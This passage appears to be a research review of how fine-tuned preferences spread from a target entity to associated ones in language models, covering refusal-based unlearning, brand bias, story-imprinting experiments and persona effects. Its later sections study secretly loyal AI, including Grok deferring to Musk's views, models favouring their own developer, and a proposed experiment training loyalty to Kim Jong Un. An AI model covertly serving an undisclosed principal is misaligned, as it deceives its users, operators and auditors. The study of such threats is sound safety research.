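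Training a model to refuse questions about someone is closer to fine-tuning a disposition than deleting facts is, since refusal is a way of treating an entity. Krishnan and colleagues tested this with small models trained from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, some repeated ten times as often as others. When they used gradient ascent on questions about these people, the models also lost some ability to complete the biographies, especially the less frequent ones. When they instead trained the models to answer "I don't know", the models learned to do so, but their accuracy on completing the biographies never fell below 98%, however often they had seen them.

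Associations can also survive stronger attempts at removal. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested models after unlearning that targeted both popular and obscure entities. For popular entities, such as Elon Musk, the models usually worked out the forbidden name in their reasoning and used it to connect facts about the person. For obscure entities, they never produced the name but still answered 60 to 90% of questions about such connections correctly. A model's failure to name a company is therefore poor evidence that it has lost the associations through which an attitude toward the company could spread.

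It may also be easier to give a model a disposition toward a whole entity than to delete everything it knows about that entity. In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) found that deleting facts about Jackie Chan one by one produced conflicting weight changes and left some facts behind. They got better results by calculating the changes together and penalising disagreement between them. The model then gave the same response, that it didn't know, to everything about Chan. Training examples that praise Apple also have similar responses, so the weight changes they cause might agree without that penalty.

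Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran the deletion experiment closest to a comparison of Apple with Brindlock, in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They tried to make Llama 2 7B forget either celebrities it knew from pretraining or invented people it had learned about in fine-tuning. One of their five methods trained the model to refuse. In a related test on the made-up authors from TOFU, the model almost stopped giving its original answers after this training, but it still picked the right answer from a list 51.5% of the time, down from 65.5%. It had mostly learned to refuse, and had forgotten much less than its answers suggested.

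When the deletion methods targeted celebrities, the model's answers about other celebrities held up about as well as its general knowledge. When they targeted invented people, three of the five methods, including refusal training, harmed the model's answers about other invented people more than its general knowledge. This fits the view that changing a model's disposition toward an unfamiliar name mainly affects other unfamiliar names, and it is some evidence against the idea that changes always spread more when the entity is known.

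But the result may reflect the names that were harmed more than the names that were targeted. The other invented people were recent additions to the model, and recent knowledge is easily disturbed. The three methods that showed the gap also trained the model to preserve its answers to ordinary trivia questions, which would have protected general knowledge and celebrities more than invented people. Plain gradient ascent, which had no such protection, didn't produce the gap in the same comparison. A fairer test would train refusal toward one known and one invented company in the same model, protect neither company's neighbours, and check both groups of neighbours after each round of training.

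## Do trained preferences spread along existing associations?

Refusing to discuss someone is a narrow disposition. Favouring a company, a country or an activity is much closer to loyalty, and several teams have trained such preferences or studied how models acquire them. But nobody appears to have trained the same preference toward both a known target and an invented one, so the evidence comes from studies with only part of that design.

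### The nearest comparisons

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven open models before and after post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant. The study described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. A score of 0 means the model favoured neither country, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China before post-training and +2.91 after, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

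They then replaced the real countries with eight invented ones. The chat version of Qwen rated Zhaodong highest, at +0.88, and Bretherland lowest, at −1.03. Mistral, a French model that disfavoured China when asked in English, rated Bretherland highest and Zhaodong well below neutral. A preference about real countries can extend to invented names that sound Chinese or English.

The score for Zhaodong is 30% of the score for China, but this ratio is not normalised spread. It compares the scores themselves rather than how much they changed during post-training, and Alibaba has not disclosed enough about that training to show whether anyone meant to favour China. The comparison also tests the wrong direction for this question. It shows favour extending to an invented name, whereas the missing experiment would train a model to favour Zhaodong and test what else it came to favour.

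Qwen's preference for China also varied with the country it was compared against. It was above +4 against Japan, the United States and France, but only +1.11 against Venezuela and +0.78 against Indonesia. One would expect this pattern if favour for China came with a less favourable view of its rivals, although the model may have favoured Venezuela and Indonesia for other reasons.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) deliberately trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow written rules that included favouring America and preferring six cheeses common there to six European ones. The training combined synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning, in which another model rewarded answers that followed the rules. Afterwards, gpt-oss-20b almost always chose an American company over a foreign one, which it had rarely done before.

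This looks like spread from a country to its companies, but the team trained the model on questions to which the pro-America rule applied, and these may have included similar choices, so the effect of direct training can't be separated from the effect of association. Testing the model on invented companies described as American would help, because it could not have seen them in training. The self-preference study by Lehr and colleagues included an invented company, but it created the preference with a prompt rather than through training.

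### What fame contributes to a brand preference

Models favour real brands over invented ones even before any preference training. Chu and Hou found this in two languages and for all four of their product types. Monaco and colleagues found that rewriting a product page to rank better in AI search did not close the gap.

But fame alone doesn't determine what models recommend. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Tapan Parikh examined three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The first stage after pretraining trains the model on example answers. The next, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains it on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

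Parikh gave each copy short lists of brands to choose from. Each list included the brand that most models give when asked to name one, such as Nike, and the one they most often pick when asked for a recommendation, such as Brooks. The table shows how often the models favoured the second over the first, averaged over the 26 product categories in which the two differ:

| Model | After pretraining | After example answers | Change from DPO (points) |
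|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 |

Reinforcement learning, the last stage, changed little. The pretrained models had already linked the recommended brands with advice. When Parikh prompted the pretrained Tulu model with "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples. After "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10.

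The DPO data contained almost nothing about these choices. Parikh searched 260,000 OLMo 3 preference pairs and found only three in which the preferred answer to a relevant request named the brand that models later picked. DPO also changed choices unrelated to brands. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% after pretraining, 27% after training on example answers and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%.

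Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the models that judged which answers were better. GPT-4o was the judge for Tulu, and DPO moved Tulu's picks about 8 points toward the brands GPT-4o recommends. This is only a partial explanation. The evidence is also limited because all three model families come from one laboratory. For OLMo 3 7B, the timing of the change depends on how it is measured, since the brands the model wrote changed during reinforcement learning and not during DPO.

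Normalised spread can't be calculated here because the training had no target, so there is no direct effect to divide by. The result still shows that preference training can change how a model treats entities its data hardly mentions. The change seems to spread according to the kind of thing an entity is, such as a specialist's brand, and not through a company's links to its founder or products.

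Prior fame had a small effect, opposite to the main hypothesis. The more readily a pretrained model named a brand, the less DPO tended to raise that brand's likelihood, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.23. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since a brand that is already likely has less room to rise. An invented company would probably gain little from such training unless the model had already been trained on text that made the company seem like a specialist's choice.

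The same data also provide a natural test of whether favour spreads to a company's other products. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of answers, while other developers' models named it in 15%. But models did not favour their developers' other products, and Google's models recommended Google Search and Chrome *less* often than other models did. If favour always followed strong associations, Google's models should have favoured Chrome. However, Google may have trained its models not to promote its products, so this is only moderate evidence against the hypothesis.

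### Preferences learned from stories

*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides the clearest measurements of a trained preference spreading to related things. It tested whether an assistant would take on the preferences of human characters in stories it was trained to write. One language model wrote dialogues in which a helpful character gives somebody good advice about spreadsheets or an emotional difficulty. A second model then turned each dialogue into a story and added body language suggesting that the helper liked or disliked the task. For instance, a helper who dislikes spreadsheets might tense briefly but still explain the formula correctly.

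Two other models checked the stories, and the team removed any in which the narration explicitly stated the preference. In one type of story, the helpers liked spreadsheets and disliked emotional support, and in another they had the opposite preferences. The team fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, an open Chinese model, on 4,000 stories of each type, with four runs per type. It then repeated the experiment with Latin and botany.

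For the test, the model had to say which of two tasks it would prefer to do. Some pairs came from the subjects in the stories and others from related subjects that the stories left out. The ratio in the last column is the gap for each pair divided by the gap for the trained pair:

| Choice | Helpers liked the first subject | Helpers disliked it | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin over botany (trained) | 81% | 22% | 59 | 1 |
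| Ancient Greek over zoology | 84% | 28% | 56 | 0.95 |
| Cryptography over mycology | 70% | 50% | 20 | 0.34 |
| Linguistics over geology | 77% | 62% | 15 | 0.25 |
| Spreadsheets over emotional support (trained) | 66% | 16% | 50 | 1 |
| Logic over comforting books and films | 61% | 32% | 29 | 0.58 |
| Tabletop strategy over heartfelt writing | 41% | 24% | 17 | 0.34 |
| Investing over celebrations and gifts | 50% | 37% | 13 | 0.26 |

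The preference for Latin carried over almost completely to Ancient Greek, but much less to more distant subjects. This fits Mehri and Schütze's relabelling result, in which labels spread between things that share a property the model can easily read. The gaps are differences between two copies of the model trained on similar stories, so they leave out any change that story training causes in general.

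Normalised spread also requires a background, and none of these pairs is entirely unrelated to the training. With linguistics and geology as a rough background, the normalised spread from Latin to Greek is (56 − 15) / 59, or about 0.7. This may be an underestimate, because linguistics is related to Latin.

Similar wording may also partly explain the figure for Greek. One Latin task was to help someone translate a short passage into English, and the Greek task was identical except for the language. Likewise, a botany task was to explain photosynthesis simply, and a zoology task was to explain animal respiration simply. Dang and colleagues found that wording can matter more than meaning in how far training effects spread. A preference for Greek over zoology could also reflect a liking for languages, a dislike of biology, or both.

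Compared with a copy trained on neutral stories, models trained on stories about liking spreadsheets chose spreadsheets 23 points more often and logic 25 points more often. Models trained on stories about disliking spreadsheets chose spreadsheets 27 points less often, but logic only 4 points less often. So the liking spread fully to logic, while the dislike hardly spread. The gaps hide this difference, so a comparison of Apple with Brindlock should report praise and criticism separately instead of averaging them.

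GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern of spread, though its preference for Latin was weaker (43% against 15%). Neutral stories alone moved GPT-4.1 substantially away from spreadsheets.

All the subjects in these experiments were familiar to the models from pretraining. A control experiment could use documents to introduce a made-up language with its own literature and a made-up sister language, then train the model to like the first. If that preference spread to the second as strongly as it did from Latin to Greek, this kind of spread would not require familiarity from pretraining.

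### Identical stories with different names

Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* comes closer to varying only what the model knows about a name. Each story had a blank for the name of the helper's university, which appeared on a cup or a sweatshirt but played no part in the plot. In half of the training stories, the helper made odd comparisons when the other character was confused. These comparisons mentioned otters if the helper came from one group of universities and octopuses if the helper came from the other.

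One group was elite universities such as Harvard and Stanford, and the other was less prestigious ones such as the University of Northern Iowa. The team also trained models with the two animals swapped, so neither animal had an advantage. When a user later said they were confused, GPT-4.1 copied the elite helpers' habit in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' habit in 21.7%.

The names must have caused the difference, since the stories were otherwise the same. But the names differ in prestige as well as in how much the model knows about them. The team proposes that the assistant somehow resembles people from elite universities internally, perhaps because it is an expert on many subjects. This fits the team's other experiments, in which the assistant copied characters more when they resembled it. For example, it copied a habit of helpful characters in about 50% of conversations and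 a habit of dismissive characters in about 10%.

The experiment measures how the model itself behaves, not whether it favours Harvard, but it shows that what a model already knows about a name can more than double the effect of the same training text. A simple extension would be to fill the blanks with invented universities, which would show whether an unknown name has as much influence as Northern Iowa or less.

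### How much one trait changes others

The story experiments tested only a few related subjects for each preference. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured spread among 24 traits, including cooperation, sycophancy and power-seeking. They strengthened one trait at a time in three models and then scored all the others. Their methods for strengthening a trait were an instruction in the prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning.

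Another model graded the answers from 0 to 100. The researchers converted the grades to log-odds and divided them by their standard deviation to make traits comparable. In the 237 runs that changed the intended trait, the other traits changed on average about a quarter as much (median ratio 0.27). The ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 across methods and models.

This average is close to normalised spread but likely overstates it. It ignores the direction of each change, so random fluctuations count as spread, and each combination of trait, model and method had only one run. It also includes what the team calls drift, changes that occur whichever trait is the target. Normalised spread would subtract drift as part of the background. Drift moved one Qwen model back toward its pretrained version.

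The pattern of changes was fairly consistent between models. Fine-tuning results from two of the models predicted those from the third with a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.32 for predictions based on associations familiar from human psychology. For instance, training a model to be cooperative made it less agreeable and more willing to comply with harmful requests. If traits spread along existing associations, those associations are often ones a person would not expect.

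An experimenter may be able to preview the effects of fine-tuning a model without training it, by telling it in the prompt to favour Apple and seeing what else changes. The changes caused by a prompt instruction correlated at 0.58 with those caused by fine-tuning, which also makes the prompt experiments of Lehr and colleagues somewhat relevant to training. But the correlation concerns which traits change relative to others, and it was measured for traits, not entities.

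Hunter and colleagues also tested whether spread works equally in both directions, as the one-step formula implies. The effect of trait A on trait B hardly predicted the effect of B on A after fine-tuning on examples (0.18), but predicted it better after reinforcement learning (0.56). The symmetry could break down when training takes many steps or when traits are already near the end of their scale. So one can't assume that training a model on praise for Apple will improve its attitude toward Jobs as much as the reverse.

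### Predicting behaviour outside the training domain

How much a disposition spreads also depends on the size of the direct effect. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion weights to give unsafe advice or to flatter the user. They trained the models on one domain, such as medicine, and tested them on others, such as cooking or DIY. They varied the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings, so the models learned the behaviour to very different degrees.

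The rates in the two domains followed a simple relationship:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_\text{other}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_\text{trained})$$

Here $p_\text{trained}$ is the rate of the behaviour in the training domain and $p_\text{other}$ is its rate in another domain. The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the probit, converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope $\beta$ and intercept $\alpha$ differ between pairs of domains, but for a given pair, the five models mostly shared the same line. For unsafe advice about medicine and DIY, the line explained 97% of the variation.

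In a harder test, the team predicted the results of a model they had left out of the calculation. These predictions explained a median of 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. There were clear exceptions, such as OLMo 3 7B, which had a slope of 0.16 when the training was about extreme sports and the test was about medicine, while the other models had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66.

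The relationship shows how much normalised spread can depend on the strength of training. Suppose, purely for illustration, that α is −1, β is 0.6 and both rates start near zero:

| Rate in the training domain | Rate in the other domain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 0.32 |
| 90% | 41% | 0.45 |
| 99% | 65% | 0.66 |

The ratio doubles even though the link between the domains stays the same, which is another reason to stop training both copies at the same direct effect. It would be better still to train several copies on each company for different lengths of time and plot the associates' scores against the company's own. If Apple's associates lay on a higher or steeper line than Brindlock's, the difference could not come from how well the copies had learned the praise.

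Most training settings moved models along the line without changing it, but the choice of layers to train did change the slope for unsafe advice. The slope for DIY was 0.63 when the team trained only three early layers on medical advice, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training late layers gave a lower slope for all ten pairs of domains. Early layers also add most of a model's information about a name, so training a preference only in the last layers might keep it from spreading to associates, though nobody seems to have tested this.

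The choice of layers made little difference for flattery, which was about as common in other domains as in the training domain. It is uncertain whether praise for a company would spread like flattery or like unsafe advice. These results also concern spread between topics of conversation, and a disposition could spread from medicine to cooking while still applying to only one entity.

### From one persona to another

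A disposition can also spread from one prompt to another. Developers often fine-tune models under a fixed instruction, such as one that gives the model a character. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask why some trained behaviour appears only under the training instruction while other behaviour spreads. They propose that a model's default persona, the assistant that answers when there is no special instruction, influences all its other personas. Training that changes the default persona should then affect behaviour under every prompt.

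To test this, they trained 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours and 15 instructions. One behaviour was mentioning goblins in every answer. They measured narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training instruction minus its average rate under other instructions, in percentage points.

Before any training, Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each instruction moved the model from its default persona. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model with and without the instruction, averaged the internal vectors at the last token of the input, and took the cosine distance between the two averages. Behaviour trained under more distant personas stayed narrower, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. They note that the strength of the correlation varies between behaviours, and suggest using the distance to judge which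 instructions keep behaviour narrower, not to predict how far it will spread.

Unlike normalised spread, narrowness is a difference between rates, so a weakly learned behaviour can look broad. The underlying rates are more informative. When the team trained Qwen to mention goblins under the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", the rate was 56.0% under that instruction and 39.4% under others, a ratio of 0.70. When they added a penalty for changing the model's answers when no instruction was present, the rates became 61.0% and 4.5%, a ratio of 0.07. Protecting the default persona in this way kept the behaviour almost entirely under its own instruction, without weakening it there.

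Earlier training can make later behaviour spread further. The team first trained a model to mention goblins under the default persona, then trained it to be sycophantic under another instruction. The sycophancy had a narrowness of 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 without the first stage. Narrowness fell even more when both stages taught the same behaviour, but that is less surprising because the model had already learned the behaviour under the default persona.

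The team also changed the distance directly by training a model on ordinary web texts to answer in a "playful mentor" persona the way it would by default. The narrowness of later sycophancy under that persona fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points. Training that made two unrelated personas more alike also lowered it, to 16.9, so extra training alone probably accounts for some of the change. The evidence is clearer for cheating on coding tests, where narrowness fell from 18.5 to −0.1 after training toward the default but rose to 26.0 after training on the unrelated personas.

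This is another reason to give the Apple copy as many background documents as the Brindlock copy. Otherwise, the extra training alone might make praise for Brindlock spread more widely.

### A shared signal for preference

Personas may share part of the mechanism behind their preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose between pairs of tasks and scored how much each model preferred each task. They looked for a direction in the model's internal vectors that predicts these scores. In Gemma 3 27B, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87, and at 0.83 on topics the researchers had left out when finding the direction.

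The direction also affects choices. When the team strengthened it on one task and weakened it on the other, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. The direction still predicted preferences when prompts gave the model other personas. Under an "evil" persona, the model's preferences correlated negatively with those of the normal assistant (−0.15), yet the assistant's direction predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. Telling the model that it adored cheese changed the direction's signal for tasks about cheese in line with the model's choices.

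This suggests that trained praise could spread in two ways. Training could connect Apple's features to the preference signal, so that the model would also favour Jobs and Beats somewhat, as in the toy model. Or it could strengthen the signal for nearly everything, which would be part of the background effect. Gilg and colleagues changed preferences with prompts and by altering the model's activations, so their results don't show which effect fine-tuning would have. The direction also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than preference.

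### The same training at different checkpoints

The result of even a carefully controlled comparison could depend on which copy of a model an experimenter uses. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested copies of the OLMo 3 and Apertus models saved at many points during pretraining. On one arithmetic test, the examples in the prompt had the answers 1, 2 and 3, but the correct next answer was 8. OLMo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and about 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

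Fine-tuning also had different effects at neighbouring checkpoints. When the team trained copies on insecure code, some became more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions, while others became slightly safer. A researcher who tested only one copy could have reached either conclusion. The results are averages over four random seeds. General instability in the model does not explain the differences, because one further step of pretraining hardly changed its behaviour.

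In one test, the prompt contained about a hundred biographical facts about an unnamed person. From 2 trillion training tokens onward, OLMo 3 32B identified Hitler from such facts about 90% of the time. Yet its accuracy on further questions, such as the name of Hitler's doctor, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. A model can therefore recognise a famous person reliably while its ability to recall that person's associates varies between checkpoints. If the spread of praise depends on those associations, it could vary in the same way.

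This seems to conflict with the consistency that Hunter and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues found between models. But those two studies used finished models and averaged over many traits or training runs, while Wen and colleagues looked for sudden changes in particular skills during pretraining. Larger models were also steadier on the easier tests. A difference in spread between Apple and Brindlock in one model would still be weak evidence about familiarity, but it would be much stronger if it appeared in several model families and at more than one checkpoint.

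## How narrow would an implanted loyalty stay?

A model's prior knowledge should matter more for loyalty than for the preferences discussed so far. A model that prefers Latin to botany only has to say so when someone asks, but a model that is loyal to a company or a president also has to work out what would help that entity, often in conversations that don't mention it.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a model as secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to the people who operate, audit or use it. This actor, called the *principal*, could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or anyone else with power.

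### Two dimensions of breadth

Kwon and colleagues describe secret loyalties along two dimensions. *Activation breadth* is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects what the model does, from a single cue to every conversation. *Action breadth* is how much the model decides for itself, from one fixed action to whatever it thinks would help. A loyalty to Apple could take any of these forms:

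| | Fixed action | Action the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow activation | When a user asks for the best phone, the model names the iPhone | When a user asks about phones, the model finds some way to help Apple, such as raising doubts about a rival's battery |
| Broad activation | The model mentions the iPhone in every answer | In any task, from tax advice to a history essay, the model looks for a chance to help Apple |

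Prior knowledge hardly matters for the first form, because a model can learn to name a Brindlock phone about as easily as an iPhone. The last form requires knowledge of who Apple's rivals are and that a bill about app stores affects the company. So familiarity should matter most for the broadest loyalties.

Neither dimension determines who else benefits. A loyalty could affect every answer but favor only Apple, or affect only shopping advice but also favor all of Apple's subsidiaries.

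Loyalty also differs from praise in having many logical consequences. If a model serves Apple, it has a reason to play down a complaint about Beats, because Apple owns Beats. Playing it down for that reason would be propagation, whereas unexplained warmth toward Steve Jobs would be spillover. A loyalty could spread to associates in both ways, and a test that measured only favour toward them wouldn't show which had happened.

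*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay about AI systems that hide their goals, lists several forms a loyalty can take. A model might promote the principal's interests, work harder or ignore restrictions when it believes a task comes from the principal, or think too highly of the principal. Nearly all the evidence on trained preferences concerns something like the last form.

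The essay also distinguishes loyalty from shared values. If a principal cares about animal welfare, one model might promote it for its own sake, and another only because the principal wants it. Only the second is loyal, and it would drop the cause if the principal did.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions when asked for its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. Its visible reasoning included a search of the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". Neither the question nor the system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI gives the model, mentioned Musk. Willison's best guess was that the search resulted from Grok's knowledge that xAI had built it and that Musk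 owned xAI.

xAI soon gave much the same explanation, which Willison (2025) quoted in a second post. When a user asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI responded by adding an instruction to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

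The behaviour was fairly narrow. According to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, a report from the news agency AFP, Grok consulted Musk's views on certain questions but not on most. The behaviour also depended on how a question was worded. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok produced a table of both sides' arguments, even though he had asked for a single word.

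Grok usually searched for Musk's posts, but it could also infer views that the posts didn't state. When a user asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, it found that Musk's recent posts didn't mention the election. It then noted that Zohran Mamdani's proposals, such as a $30 minimum wage, might conflict with Musk's vision. Mehri and Schütze call this kind of inference statistical generalisation. In their example, a model should infer that a woman who grew up in France, went to French schools and writes in French is a native French speaker, even if no text states it. Such rules have exceptions. Grok could extend Musk's views to a new question because it had a lot of prior knowledge about him, which it would have lacked for an invented owner.

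Kwon and colleagues cite the case as evidence that a deployed model can defer to one person without telling its users. It is weaker evidence of loyalty, because no one has shown that xAI intended the behaviour and users could see the searches. Grok may have taken "you" to mean the company, which would also explain why asking the question with "one" produced such a different answer. In one user's test, it looked up Grok's own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". That looks more like uncertainty about whose opinion to report than an attempt to promote Musk's interests.

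Later, in November 2025, The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius* reported on a series of answers in which Grok flattered Musk. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had tricked the model, but many of the questions were open-ended. Nobody has established whether the praise had the same cause as the searches. If it did, instructing the model not to defer to Musk's opinions had not stopped it from overrating him.

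### Partiality toward the maker

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) measured how much models from seven AI companies favour their own developer. They gave 21 models 206 negative news stories about those companies, with 25 questions such as whether a story was accurate or how it reflected on the company. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper then estimated each company's *partiality*, allowing for differences between models, stories, questions and judges. A partiality of 0 means a company's models treated stories about it no differently from stories about the others, and 1 would mean they were always entirely favourable to their own company and entirely unfavourable to the others.

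The last column below shows how many news stories about each company the initial search produced, as a rough measure of recent press coverage:

| Company | Partiality | Stories found |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 99 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 99 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 405 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 775 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | 25 |
| Meta | −0.003 | 419 |
| Google | −0.011 | 755 |

The first four results are statistically clear, and the other three are indistinguishable from zero. Partiality doesn't rise with press coverage, and the two most partial companies had much less coverage than Google or OpenAI. But seven companies are too few to establish a pattern, they train their models differently, and recent coverage is a poor substitute for measuring familiarity directly.

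The method also can't show how the partiality spreads. It compares how a model treats its own company with how it treats all the others, so favouring xAI looks the same as disfavouring its competitors. For all four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model tested was the least partial. Finke and Casper suggest that developers may be reducing the bias, that newer models may be better at recognising tests, or that the pattern may be a coincidence.

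They also offer three possible causes. The company might intend the bias, it might cause the bias by accident (for instance, by training on its employees' writing), or the model might have come to protect its maker's reputation as a goal of its own. The essay on hidden goals gives reasons why loyalty could arise without anyone intending it. Serving one's creator is a simple goal for a model that knows who made it, and pretraining text contains many people and fictional characters who are loyal to their creators. Neither reason requires the model to know much else about its maker. This fits the self-preference experiment by Lehr and colleagues, in which GPT-4o favoured an invented company as soon as a prompt named that company as GPT-4o's developer.

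### Is a famous principal easier to serve?

Researchers disagree about how much training a loyalty would take. Some argue that a capable model would need to learn very little. Pretraining has already taught it how people behave when they secretly favour a cause, because the text includes so much writing by advertisers, propagandists and others with undeclared interests. Pretraining has also taught it what the Chinese Communist Party is, what the party wants and what help it would value, and similar facts about many fairly obscure organisations. If the principal were an invented union of pipefitters in Birmingham, however, the model would have to guess what the union wanted.

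The other side accepts most of this, but replies that a model can know a principal's aims without being disposed to pursue them. On this view, the hard part is instilling a stable tendency to pursue those aims in situations unlike the training examples, which probably takes more training than instilling a fixed response to a fixed cue. The first side points out that models have taken on the persona of a famous dictator after brief training. The other side answers that imitating a dictator's way of speaking doesn't require planning on anyone's behalf.

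The Bielik results support the second side's distinction, since the models registered that an athlete was unfamiliar but hardly ever acted on it. The self-preference results favour the first side, since a one-sentence instruction reversed a model's preferences. But Slocum and colleagues found that models often dropped beliefs supplied by a prompt when challenged. Prompts may therefore show what a loyalty would look like once it exists, but not how easily training could produce a lasting one.

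The model can infer some of an invented principal's aims from its category. A pipefitters' union presumably wants higher wages and safer work, and an invented company wants sales and a good reputation. This is similar to how the toy model spreads favour toward Brindlock through what all companies have in common. But the model would have no specific information, such as which politician the union opposes. Its help would therefore probably be generic, while its help for a famous principal could extend to particular allies, enemies and disputes.

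Familiarity also has drawbacks. A model's knowledge of a president stops at the end of its training data, so a model that acted on that knowledge would serve outdated aims if the president had since changed policy or fallen out with an ally. The public record of a famous person also contains contradictions, and the model would have to decide whether to follow that person's instructions, stated values or actual behaviour. With Brindlock, the few documents that introduced the company would settle most of these questions.

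### From one autocrat to autocrats in general

Suppose someone trained a model to favour Kim Jong Un's position whenever a conversation turned to the Korean peninsula, and to behave normally otherwise. The model might learn something broader, such as sympathy for authoritarian governments everywhere. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can have such broad effects. However, in the few published experiments, loyalties that researchers deliberately trained have stayed within their intended bounds.

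This suggests that the worst case isn't typical, but small effects are easy to miss. Researchers would notice slightly more warmth toward the leader of Belarus only if they had measured the model's attitude to him before and after training. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that edits can disturb facts with no obvious connection to the edited ones, so even carefully chosen test questions could miss some of the spread.

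The essay's distinction between loyalty and shared values suggests how a model could learn the broader lesson. An example in which the model defends Kim's government fits loyalty to Kim and a general preference for one-man rule equally well. A dispute between Kim and another autocrat would help distinguish the two, because a model loyal to Kim should side with him, while one that prefers one-man rule has no particular reason to.

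A loyalty that spreads too broadly is also a problem for whoever wants it. According to the essay, that person succeeds only if the model acquires the specific goal they intended, while any hidden goal can harm everyone else. A model that defended every autocrat would be less useful to Kim and would attract more attention. But it could still do harm, even if its maker considered it a failure.

### Forecasts for two principals

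An experimenter could train two copies of a model to be loyal, one to Kim Jong Un and the other to Brindlock, an invented company. The second copy would first learn from separate documents that Brindlock makes phones, was founded by Owen Tarrant and has a rival, also invented. The loyalty examples would name only the principal. An invented company is an unlikely principal in practice, but a real company founded after pretraining ended would be just as unfamiliar to the model.

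Nobody has run this experiment, so the entries in the table are forecasts. They apply the predictors from earlier experiments to a case those experiments didn't test:

| Predictor | Forecast for Kim Jong Un | Forecast for Brindlock |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between gradients, as in GradSim and the toy model | The model grows warmer toward North Korea and its officials, and somewhat warmer toward other national leaders | It grows slightly warmer toward companies in general |
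| Linear readability | The loyalty reaches people who share an easily read property with Kim, such as leading a country | It reaches few others, unless the documents made some property of Brindlock easy to read |
| Combining separate facts | It reaches Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, and his party | It reaches Tarrant only if the model reasons in writing |
| Surprise and contradiction | The training meets resistance and does more damage to other knowledge | The training meets little resistance, but the company's name turns up where it doesn't belong |
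| Persona distance | The loyalty stays mostly under the instruction used in training, if serving Kim is far from the model's default persona | It appears under more instructions, because helping a company is closer to the default |

The safest forecast is that the model's disposition toward Kim's close associates would change more than its disposition toward Brindlock's, relative to the change toward the principal. Three of the predictors support this, and *Story Imprinting* found that a preference for spreadsheets also carried over to related analytical tasks. The main evidence against it is that Google's models didn't favour Google's other products. The forecast would be wrong if Tarrant gained as much as Kim Yo Jong when the model had to answer immediately.

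The predictions differ most for South Korea. It shares a language, a peninsula and much of its history with North Korea, so the overlap between gradients implies that loyalty to Kim would make the model a little warmer toward it. A model that actually pursued Kim's interests would treat South Korea as an opponent. The same model could do both, if its immediate answers follow the overlap and its answers with written reasoning take the conflict into account. An experimenter could check this by asking the same questions with and without written reasoning, and a difference would also help to separate spillover from propagation.

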